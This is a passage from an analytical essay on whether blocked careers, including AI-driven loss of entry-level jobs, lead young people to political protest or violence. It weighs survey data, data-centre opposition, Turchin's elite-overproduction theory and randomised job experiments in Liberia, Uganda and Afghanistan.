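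American payroll data help explain this result. Employment in exposed jobs fell among workers aged 22 to 25 but not among experienced ones. An established programmer may gain from AI while his employer stops recruiting beginners. A study of people who hold exposed jobs would then consist mostly of those who gained, and would miss those who lost out because they would be working in shops or still applying.

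People who lose a job may also lose more than pay. Jacobs grouped workers by what they valued most in their work. Those who worked mainly for money were the most pessimistic about AI's political effects and the most supportive of redistribution. But expecting AI to harm jobs in one's own industry was most strongly linked to political pessimism, and to the belief that the system is "rigged", among people who valued purpose, colleagues or status. This fits relative deprivation better than opportunity cost. It also suggests that an income guarantee might not satisfy the people who react most strongly. Jacobs warns that the survey cannot establish causation, and people who think everything is rigged may expect the worst of AI as well.

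### Who has acted

In 2026, American graduates booed speakers who praised AI at their degree ceremonies. This is the closest the backlash has come to a protest by young people with blocked careers, since the graduates had just finished their training and were about to look for their first jobs or had already failed to find one. Booing in a crowd takes no organising and carries almost no risk, so it is much better evidence of the graduates' mood than of a movement. Recordings also cannot show whether graduates with job offers booed less than the others.

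Data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on, have met more organised resistance. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, a farming community in Michigan, voted against a giant data centre for OpenAI and Oracle. The developer and landowners sued, the township settled, and construction went ahead. That November, Georgia voters replaced two Republicans on the commission that regulates electricity prices. The Democrats who won had campaigned against rising bills, which they linked to data centres.

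Opponents of data centres usually object to higher bills, noise, water use and the loss of farmland, and they would have much the same objections whatever the computers were used for. People who speak at American planning meetings also tend to be older than their neighbours and likelier to own their homes, unlike young people shut out of stable work. When opponents raise jobs, they mainly complain that a data centre employs few people once it is built, so the town gives up land for little work.

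The November 2026 elections are weak evidence of how much this opposition matters, because people choosing a member of Congress were also judging the president, the parties and the cost of living. The vote in Georgia is better evidence, since the commission does little except regulate utilities. But bills there had risen for several reasons, so a vote against the commission was not necessarily a vote against AI.

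Violence has been rare. In April 2026 a 20-year-old man threw a firebomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. His age fits the theory of blocked careers, but prosecutors said he was carrying a document that warned of human extinction from AI, which is a different complaint from being unable to find work. The same month someone fired 13 shots at the front door of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note that read "No data centers". Nothing in the note indicates the gunman's age or work.

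Wilkins also mentions surveys in which a surprising number of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI. This is the nearest modern equivalent to breaking a threshing machine, but only people with jobs can resist this way.

### Warnings of unrest

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a political scientist at the Royal Military College of Canada, makes the most developed case that violence will grow. In a paper on AI and populist backlash, which Wilkins quotes, he argues that "AI generates the structural conditions historically associated with the onset of political violence." He points to decisions people had no say in, such as data centres in small towns, surveillance by corporate security firms, and public money for technology companies' projects.

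He also expects attackers to change targets as executives hire more bodyguards. They may turn to researchers on open campuses, electrical substations that supply company sites, and local politicians who approved a data centre. The Indianapolis shooting fits the prediction about politicians, though a local politician is an obvious target for local anger whether or not executives have bodyguards.

Veilleux-Lepage's argument is weakest where it moves from conditions to violence, because many countries have had angry citizens, unpopular companies and high-handed governments without an outbreak of political violence. It is more useful for identifying who might be in danger than for predicting how much violence there will be. It also relies much more on a lack of consent than on a lack of careers.

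Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, warns in *Unemployment could hit 25% among recent grads and trigger 'unprecedented' social disruption* (Fore, 2025) that unemployment among recent graduates could reach that level within two to three years. He asks how anyone will reach mid-career if employers eliminate entry-level jobs. A year later, the New York Fed's unemployment rate for recent graduates was slightly lower than when he spoke. His deadline has not passed, but the rate would now have to rise very steeply to reach 25% in time. Young Spaniards faced unemployment well above 25% when they occupied the squares, and they did so peacefully, so the Spanish precedent is also less alarming than his language suggests.

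The British figure of 22% who expect civil unrest has attracted the most attention. These respondents agreed that AI will eliminate jobs fast enough to cause unrest, although Euronews (2026) reported the weaker claim that unrest "could" follow. Either version is a prediction about other people, so people who fear riots and people who would welcome them could both agree with it.

Students are more likely than the public to expect unrest, but that does not mean they are more likely to take part. They also think better of AI, and 60% of them expect it to have made the job market much tougher by the time they graduate, so they may simply have thought about the subject more. To measure willingness, a survey would have to ask people whether they would march, block a road or damage property, and many would not answer honestly. Even honest answers would greatly overstate how many people would act.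 Only about one in fourteen of the people who told Battiston and colleagues that they would sign a petition did so, though signing takes less than a minute.

### Careers, bills, billionaires or the technology itself

Blocked careers probably explain much of why young people's opinion of AI has worsened. Young people say that AI threatens their prospects, they feel more at risk than older workers, and entry-level jobs have become scarcer, whatever the cause. But blocked careers explain much less of what people have done. Higher bills and unwanted buildings better explain the opposition to data centres, and fear of AI itself seems to have motivated the attack on Altman's house.

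Almost every group distrusts the rich. In the British survey, 65% of the public and 58% of employers expected the economic benefits of AI to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and 7% of the public thought that everyone would share them fairly. This distrust is too widespread to explain on its own why one person protests and another does not, but it may help turn private troubles into political ones. A higher electricity bill is more annoying when a billionaire's data centre nearby is using the power, and a rejection letter is harder to accept from an industry whose leaders boasted that they would make the applicant unnecessary. Protesters in Bangladesh and Nepal were similarly angry about who got ahead as well as about how few people could.

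The difference between opinion and action may also have practical causes. An opponent of a data centre knows which building she wants to stop, which board will decide and when it meets, whereas a graduate who has sent 450 applications does not know which employers would have hired her without AI, and has no meeting at which to object. She would need a party or a union to turn her complaint into a demand. When Battiston and colleagues ran their survey in 2024, AI barely featured in parties' programmes in Europe or the United States. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of parties in 33 parliaments, argues that the politics of AI now goes beyond compensating people who lose their jobs, and includes rules on how fast and on what terms employers may adopt it. Graduates could vote for such rules before they had suffered any loss that a survey could measure.

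## Comparisons across many countries, and experiments that gave young people work

The uprisings in Tunisia, Bangladesh and Nepal are well known because they brought down governments. Countries where young people had equally poor prospects but did not revolt get less attention, so a list of revolts exaggerates how often blocked careers lead to one. Researchers who compare dozens of countries can include those without uprisings, but they have to use crude measures. Hardly any government counts the people who prepared for a career and could not enter it, so these studies rely on substitutes such as how many young people a country has or how many are out of work.

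### Youth bulges

Henrik Urdal's *A Clash of Generations?* (2006) compared countries between 1950 and 2000 and found that armed conflict was more likely to break out where people aged 15 to 24 made up a larger share of the adult population. Azeng and Yogo summarise his figures in *Youth Unemployment, Education and Political Instability* (2015). Each extra percentage point raised the risk by more than 4%. In 2000 the share was about 15% in the typical developed country and at least 35% in 44 developing ones. Urdal found that the risk was 150% higher where young people exceeded 35% of adults, which matches the effect of a 20-point gap if the risk grows by about 4.7% with each point. New conflicts are still rare. If a country with few young people had a 2% chance of one in a given year, a similar country with many young people would have a 5% chance.

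The link between youth bulges and conflict held after Urdal allowed for economic development, democracy and earlier conflicts, but it doesn't show that a lack of jobs was the reason. A large cohort may crowd the job market, but it also gives rebels more people to recruit, even if all of them have work. Young people can also be shut out of stable work without a youth bulge, as they were in Spain and Japan, which both had ageing populations.

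### Youth unemployment in 40 developing countries

Azeng and Yogo studied unemployment directly in 40 developing countries from 1991 to 2009. They compared it with attempted coups and with a political violence score that adds up the severity of civil and ethnic conflicts. Other researchers have cited an earlier version of their paper as evidence that youth unemployment makes conflict more likely. But GSDRC, a research service for aid agencies, summarizes the effect on violence as positive but not robust, meaning that it doesn't hold up when the calculation is changed in reasonable ways.

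Azeng and Yogo contributed to the disagreement by writing in their abstract that they confirm the effect on violence and, three sentences later, that the relationship between youth unemployment and instability is not robust. Their results are clearer than the abstract. The estimated effect on violence is positive and statistically significant in all eight versions of the calculation. A ten-point rise in their measure of youth unemployment goes with a rise of 0.25 to 1.7 in the violence score, which averages 0.7. The effect on attempted coups disappears when they allow for fixed differences between countries, but the data include only seven attempts, too few to support any conclusion.

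Azeng and Yogo remain cautious about concluding that unemployment causes unrest, because slow growth, inflation and inequality could cause both.

The measure itself is a bigger problem. It is the share of unemployed people who are aged 15 to 24, not the share of young people who are unemployed. If half of a country's unemployed are young and a slump doubles unemployment at every age, the measure stays at 50%, although young people's prospects are far worse. If older workers then find jobs and young ones don't, the measure rises, although nothing has changed for the young. It also tends to be higher where more of the population is young, so the study may partly be repeating Urdal's finding.

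The sample is also lopsided. About 60% of the 421 yearly observations come from Latin America and the Caribbean. Liberia and Sierra Leone, which had two of the worst civil wars of the period, contribute only one observation each.

Azeng and Yogo also conclude that education weakens the effect of unemployment on violence, as the opportunity-cost theory predicts. But when they control for inequality and democracy, which leaves only 143 observations, education strengthens the effect. Their results therefore don't establish whether jobless graduates are more or less likely to turn to violence than other jobless people.

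The economist Christopher Cramer was more sceptical in a 2011 review for the World Bank. He looked at comparisons of many countries, statistical studies of single countries, and fieldwork, and found no convincing evidence that unemployment mechanically causes violent conflict in developing countries. He thought the evidence on youth unemployment was weaker still. He also pointed out that many jobs in poor countries are so bad that rebels could probably recruit just as easily among people with jobs.

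Studies of individual conflicts disagree, as one would expect if Cramer is right. Half of the al-Shabaab fighters interviewed by Botha and Abdile (2014) had been unemployed when they joined the Somali insurgency, and the rest had low-income jobs. In the Niger Delta, Oyefusi (2010) found that unemployed young people were more willing than others to take up arms, but across all ages the unemployed were less willing. Surveys of Arab protesters, which are more relevant to street politics, found no clear difference between people with and without work.

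### How Turchin measures surplus elites

Unemployment figures don't include people working below their training, such as a trained lawyer who sells insurance. Such people are central to Peter Turchin's theory of elite overproduction. Turchin builds on the work of the sociologist Jack Goldstone, who compared revolutions to earthquakes, in which pressure builds slowly and is released suddenly. Turchin thinks researchers can measure the pressure but can't predict the trigger. He attributes the pressure to falling living standards, competition within the elite, and a state that is short of money and public trust.

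Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, multiply these together to get a Political Stress Indicator:

- **Popular discontent** = (1/w) × (share of the population living in cities) × (share aged 20 to 29), where w is workers' wages relative to GDP per head.
- **Elite competition** = (1/ε) × (e/s), where ε is the average elite income relative to GDP per head, e is the elite's share of the population, and s is the number of government employees per head, which stands for the supply of positions.
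- **State weakness** = (national debt ÷ GDP) × (share of people who distrust the government).

In the model, the elite divides up whatever the economy produces beyond workers' pay, so ε = (1 − wλ)/e, where λ is the share of the population in the labour force. Elite competition therefore equals e² / [s(1 − wλ)]. If the elite doubles in size and nothing else changes, this component quadruples, because twice as many people are competing for the same offices and each has half the income.

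Turchin and Korotayev derive the number of surplus aspirants from wages, not from data on graduates or applicants. They calculate the size of the elite with the equation de/dt = μ₀(w₀ − w)/w. When relative wages (w) fall below a certain level (w₀), business owners keep more of the surplus, and they assume that more people then enter the elite. A long fall in relative wages therefore raises popular discontent at once and elite numbers gradually. Because both components depend on wages, they are not independent evidence, and a rise in the indicator doesn't show that anyone's career was blocked.

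Turchin's *When A.I. Comes for the Elites* also offers more direct evidence. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 in 2010. About a quarter of the starting salaries that law graduates reported clustered around $190,000 and about half around $60,000, with almost none in between. Turchin regards many in the lower group as failed aspirants, and expects generative AI to make their position much worse. This fits the idea of a blocked career ladder well, because both groups paid for the same training. Compact's *End Times*, a review of Turchin's book of that name, cites his finding that the number of households worth at least $10 million rose from 66,000 in 1983 to 693,000 in 2019, or from 0.08% of households to 0.54%. These people have already succeeded, so they are surplus only if many of them also want political office.

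### The forecast for 2010–2020

In 2010 Turchin forecast that the United States and western Europe would probably become more unstable over the next decade. According to Time, he expected the turmoil in America to peak around 2020. His view was unusual because riots in the main Western countries had been declining for 25 to 40 years.

To check the forecast, Turchin and Korotayev used a database that counts peaceful anti-government demonstrations of at least 100 people and riots, defined as violent clashes involving more than 100. Both became about ten times as frequent in the United States and Britain after 2010. In America, demonstrations outnumbered riots by five to one, whereas riots had been more common in the 1960s. Turchin and Korotayev concluded that the models' predictions were accurate. Their data ended in 2018, but the protests over the killing of George Floyd in 2020 and the attack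 on the Capitol in January 2021 made the forecast look better still.

Turchin deserves credit for the forecast, but it is weak evidence for elite overproduction in particular. The indicator multiplies three pressures, so any of them could have been responsible. Protest also rose around the same time in France, Italy and Spain, for which there was no full model. Elites, debts and wages are unlikely to have reached a breaking point in five countries at once by coincidence, and a shared cause such as the financial crisis or the spread of smartphones is at least as plausible. The protest counts also do not show who was demonstrating. Turchin explains the peak in American unrest around 1970 with a separate fifty-year cycle that is not part of the theory, and that cycle was also due to peak around 2020.

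Japan may provide a better test. In September 2025 Orlandi and Turchin published a forecast of Japanese instability up to 2050, which they plan to check after ten years, according to the archive Peter Turchin's *Work on Elite Dynamics and Inequality*. They measured the three pressures from the 1990s onwards, when the "ice age" generation could not find permanent jobs but stayed quiet. If the index rose then, they will have to explain why there was so little unrest.

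### Objections and replies

In *There Is No Surplus Elite in America*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk rejects the theory for America but accepts a version of it for poorer countries. He traces the underlying idea to Alexis de Tocqueville and to Samuel Huntington, who argued in 1968 that rapid modernisation produces more educated people than the economy can employ. In 1960, South Korea's law schools produced about eighteen times as many graduates as the profession could absorb, and students led the uprising that brought down the country's president.

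Mounk mainly objects that Turchin changes what he means by "elite". If it means everyone with a degree, American graduates are doing well. Median household income is $117,600 for Americans with a bachelor's degree and $80,610 for all households, and graduates are no more likely to be underemployed than they were thirty years ago. If it means people who want to be famous novelists or professors, there have always been too many of them, and nearly all can find decent work in another field. Mounk adds that the rise of Donald Trump, the most important recent change in American politics, owes more to working-class voters than to disappointed academics. The historian Steven Mintz (2026) similarly argues in *Elite Overproduction and the Future of the Humanities* that surpluses of educated people are the historical norm and that the plentiful academic jobs after the Second World War were the exception.

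The criticism of Turchin's definitions is convincing, because the numbers of lawyers, graduates and people worth $10 million can grow at different rates, and these groups can want different things. The figures on graduates' incomes are less damaging to his argument, because relative deprivation depends on what people expected. Recent graduates used to have lower unemployment than other workers but now have higher unemployment.

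An article in the British magazine UnHerd tested the theory on individuals using the British Election Study, a long-running survey of voters. Highly educated people with low incomes were not more left-wing than other highly educated people, nor much more likely to support Jeremy Corbyn, the left-wing leader of the Labour Party. The author also found that PhD students held the most radical views on identity politics but seemed to become more moderate after leaving university for work. If blocked careers were radicalising them, at least those who had wanted to stay should have become more radical after leaving.

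This is a more relevant test than a count of riots, but the article gives no sample sizes. Low income is also a poor measure of disappointment, because a graduate who always meant to be a vicar may be poor and content. Kurer and van Staalduinen measured how far Germans had fallen short of what their upbringing led them to expect, and found a modest link between that shortfall and voting for radical parties.

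Turchin has mostly replied to other critics. In *On Testing Theories in History*, he told the historian Bret Devereaux that the main test of his theory was the United States since 1789, and that the theory had done well there and in other countries. When the writer Scott Alexander wondered whether Turchin chose whichever data series happened to fit, Turchin answered in *Why Theory Is Important* that the theory determines which variables matter. This is a fair reply about which variables to study, but it leaves him free to choose how to measure each one, which is Mounk's point.

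*When A.I. Comes for the Elites* contains a better answer to the objection about Trump's voters. Turchin thinks ordinary people's discontent achieves little until members of the elite who have broken with the system organise it. His theory is therefore about the leaders, and it is compatible with most of Trump's supporters being working-class. But it requires the leaders to have had frustrated ambitions, and many were already rich. Turchin also accepts that the American youth bulge peaked in the late 2010s, though he doesn't consider it the most important pressure.

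### France and India in 2026

Journalists applied the theory widely in the autumn of 2026, after violent protests in Paris. French high-school students had been walking out since mid-September over teacher shortages, crowded classes and the national system that allocates university places. The sociologist Monique Dagnaud doubts that poor careers are the main reason why many educated young people in France are drawn to the far left. She accepts that they have reason to feel their studies pay badly. But Dagnaud (2026), in *Jeunesse*, points out that nine in ten people with master's-level degrees had a job six years after leaving education. That figure doesn't show whether the jobs required the degree, so it weakens the claim that graduates are shut out of work more than the claim that they are disappointed.

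Peter Turchin opposed restricting access to university in an October 2026 article in *Le Monde*, listed in his archive. This is sensible for someone who thinks there are too many aspirants, since Prussia's restrictions in the 1820s helped produce a shortage of graduates and then another surplus.

A case in India fits the theory better. In May 2026 the chief justice compared some activists and unemployed young people to cockroaches, and later said he had meant people with fraudulent degrees, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *42% of America's recent college grads are working jobs that don't need a degree*. Abhijeet Dipke, a 30-year-old graduate of Boston University, responded with a parody political party that grew into a protest movement. It mainly protested against leaks of national exam papers, including the one that selects medical students, and the education minister resigned in July.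 Much as Turchin would expect, an educated organiser turned other people's frustration into a campaign. But like the Bangladeshi students, the protesters were complaining that the competition for places was unfair, not that there were too few places.

### Marriage costs and Boko Haram

Young men can also turn to violence because they cannot marry. In parts of northern Nigeria, a man pays a bride-price to his wife's family, and some men have several wives. If 20 men in a village of 100 men and 100 women have two wives each, the other 80 men have only 60 women left to marry. In practice, men mostly wait longer to marry, and poorer men wait longest.

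The economist Jonah Rexer argued in *The Brides of Boko Haram* (2022) that an unequal distribution of wives among men helps the Islamist insurgency recruit, because Boko Haram arranged cheap marriages for its fighters, some of them to women and girls it had abducted. He found more militant activity in villages where the distribution was more unequal. Those villages could differ from others in many ways, so he used rainfall as an instrumental variable. Young women tended to marry later after good rains, which changed how unequally wives were distributed, especially where polygamy was common.

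Rain also affects harvests, so the method works only if earlier rainfall had no lasting effect on violence through poverty. Attackers also may not have come from the places they attacked. Still, this is better evidence that blocked marriages can lead to violence than anything available for Egypt, where the wait for marriage had stopped growing before the revolution. Boko Haram could also give recruits wives, whereas street protesters can only demand that others make marrying cheaper.

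### Farm work in Liberia, grants in Uganda

Berman and colleagues found fewer insurgent attacks where unemployment was higher, but comparing places can't show what would happen if someone gave the unemployed work. Researchers can test this by offering work or money to people chosen at random.

*Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion?* (Blattman and Annan, 2016) studied about 1,100 men in Liberia, many of them former fighters, who were making a living from illegal mining or from rubber plantations they had occupied. A charity offered a randomly chosen group farm training, counselling and supplies to start farming. Fourteen months after the programme ended, the men who had accepted were doing more farm work, earning more from it and spending less time on illegal work, although most had not given it up entirely. They also showed less interest in fighting as mercenaries in a war in neighbouring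 Ivory Coast.

The effect was strongest among men who had not received their supplies and were expecting a cash payment instead. They apparently missed out because of a delivery problem rather than the design of the experiment, so this comparison is less reliable than the main one. But it suggests that a future reward can keep people out of trouble. Training without supplies seemed to have little effect.

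In 2008 the Ugandan government invited groups of young people in the north to propose small businesses. It funded 265 of the 535 eligible groups, chosen at random, with grants of nearly $400 per person. Blattman, Emeriau and Fiala (2018) report in *Do anti-poverty programs sway voters?* that the grants had raised employment by 17% and earnings by 38% after four years. The original 2014 study describes the 17% as a rise in hours worked, and found no effect on protest or antisocial behaviour.

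The recipients were no more likely to vote for the ruling party, whose government had given them the grants, but they campaigned and voted slightly more for the opposition. An earlier version, Blattman, Emeriau and Fiala (2017), did not describe this shift as slight and also reported that more recipients had joined opposition parties, so the published estimate is safer. Because the government chose the groups by lottery, the grants almost certainly caused the change.

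Lyall, Zhou and Imai (2020) found a different political result in an experiment with 2,597 young people in Kandahar, Afghanistan. Vocational training alone improved participants' livelihoods but barely changed whom they supported in the war. A cash payment alone raised support for the government only briefly. People who received both training and cash earned more and supported the government more for at least eight months.

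### Why anger can outlast a rise in income

In Liberia the programme competed with other paid work. A man who spends more hours farming has fewer left for illegal mining, and if he earns more at home, a mercenary recruiter has to offer him more. Protest takes little time and rarely pays, so a better income does much less to discourage it. This is probably why the Ugandan grants raised earnings substantially without changing how often people protested.

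Blattman and colleagues suggest three reasons why the opposition gained. Recipients may have credited someone other than the government for the money. Working in a group may have exposed them to more political discussion. Or they may have become less dependent on gifts and favours from the ruling party. A poor farmer who relies on a local official for seed, for example, has more reason to keep quiet about supporting the opposition than a carpenter with his own tools. On this last explanation, which they emphasised in the earlier version, the grants made existing discontent safer to express.

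The experiments can't show which explanation is right. Whichever is right, a higher income leaves many grievances in place, such as corrupt officials and unfair exams. It can also raise people's expectations, so relative deprivation could persist or grow. In Tunisia, people in middle-class jobs were at least as likely to join the revolution as educated people without work, so there is no reason to expect a job to make someone support the government.

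### What these programmes can show about graduate careers

Few of the people in the Liberian and Ugandan experiments had prepared for a profession. They lacked money, tools and practical skills, and the programmes gave them some of these. A grant might help a computer science graduate who can't find a first job to start a business, but it wouldn't give her the junior post in which programmers usually learn the trade. A blocked career also differs from poverty largely because it involves a broken promise, and the programmes didn't restore anything their participants had been promised.

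The effects may not last, either. When researchers returned to the Ugandan groups nine years after the grants, those without a grant had largely caught up in employment and earnings. The grants therefore sped up recipients' careers more than they changed where recipients ended up. The Liberian study stopped after fourteen months, so it can't show whether the same thing happened there.

Experiments also usually help only a small share of the people who need work. If 100 graduates are competing for one post, coaching ten of them changes who gets it, but 99 are still disappointed. The coaching may make the ten feel better and the other 90 feel worse. If anger spreads through families and friends, helping a few people may do little to reduce it across a generation, while opening thousands of posts could have a larger effect than any experiment would suggest.

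A closer test would compare candidates who narrowly passed a civil service exam with those who narrowly failed. The two groups would be similar in ability and background, so later differences in how they voted or whether they protested would mostly reflect getting the post. This would still not measure the effect of closing the route altogether, as China did in 1905, because someone who fails by one mark in China or Bangladesh today can try again next year.
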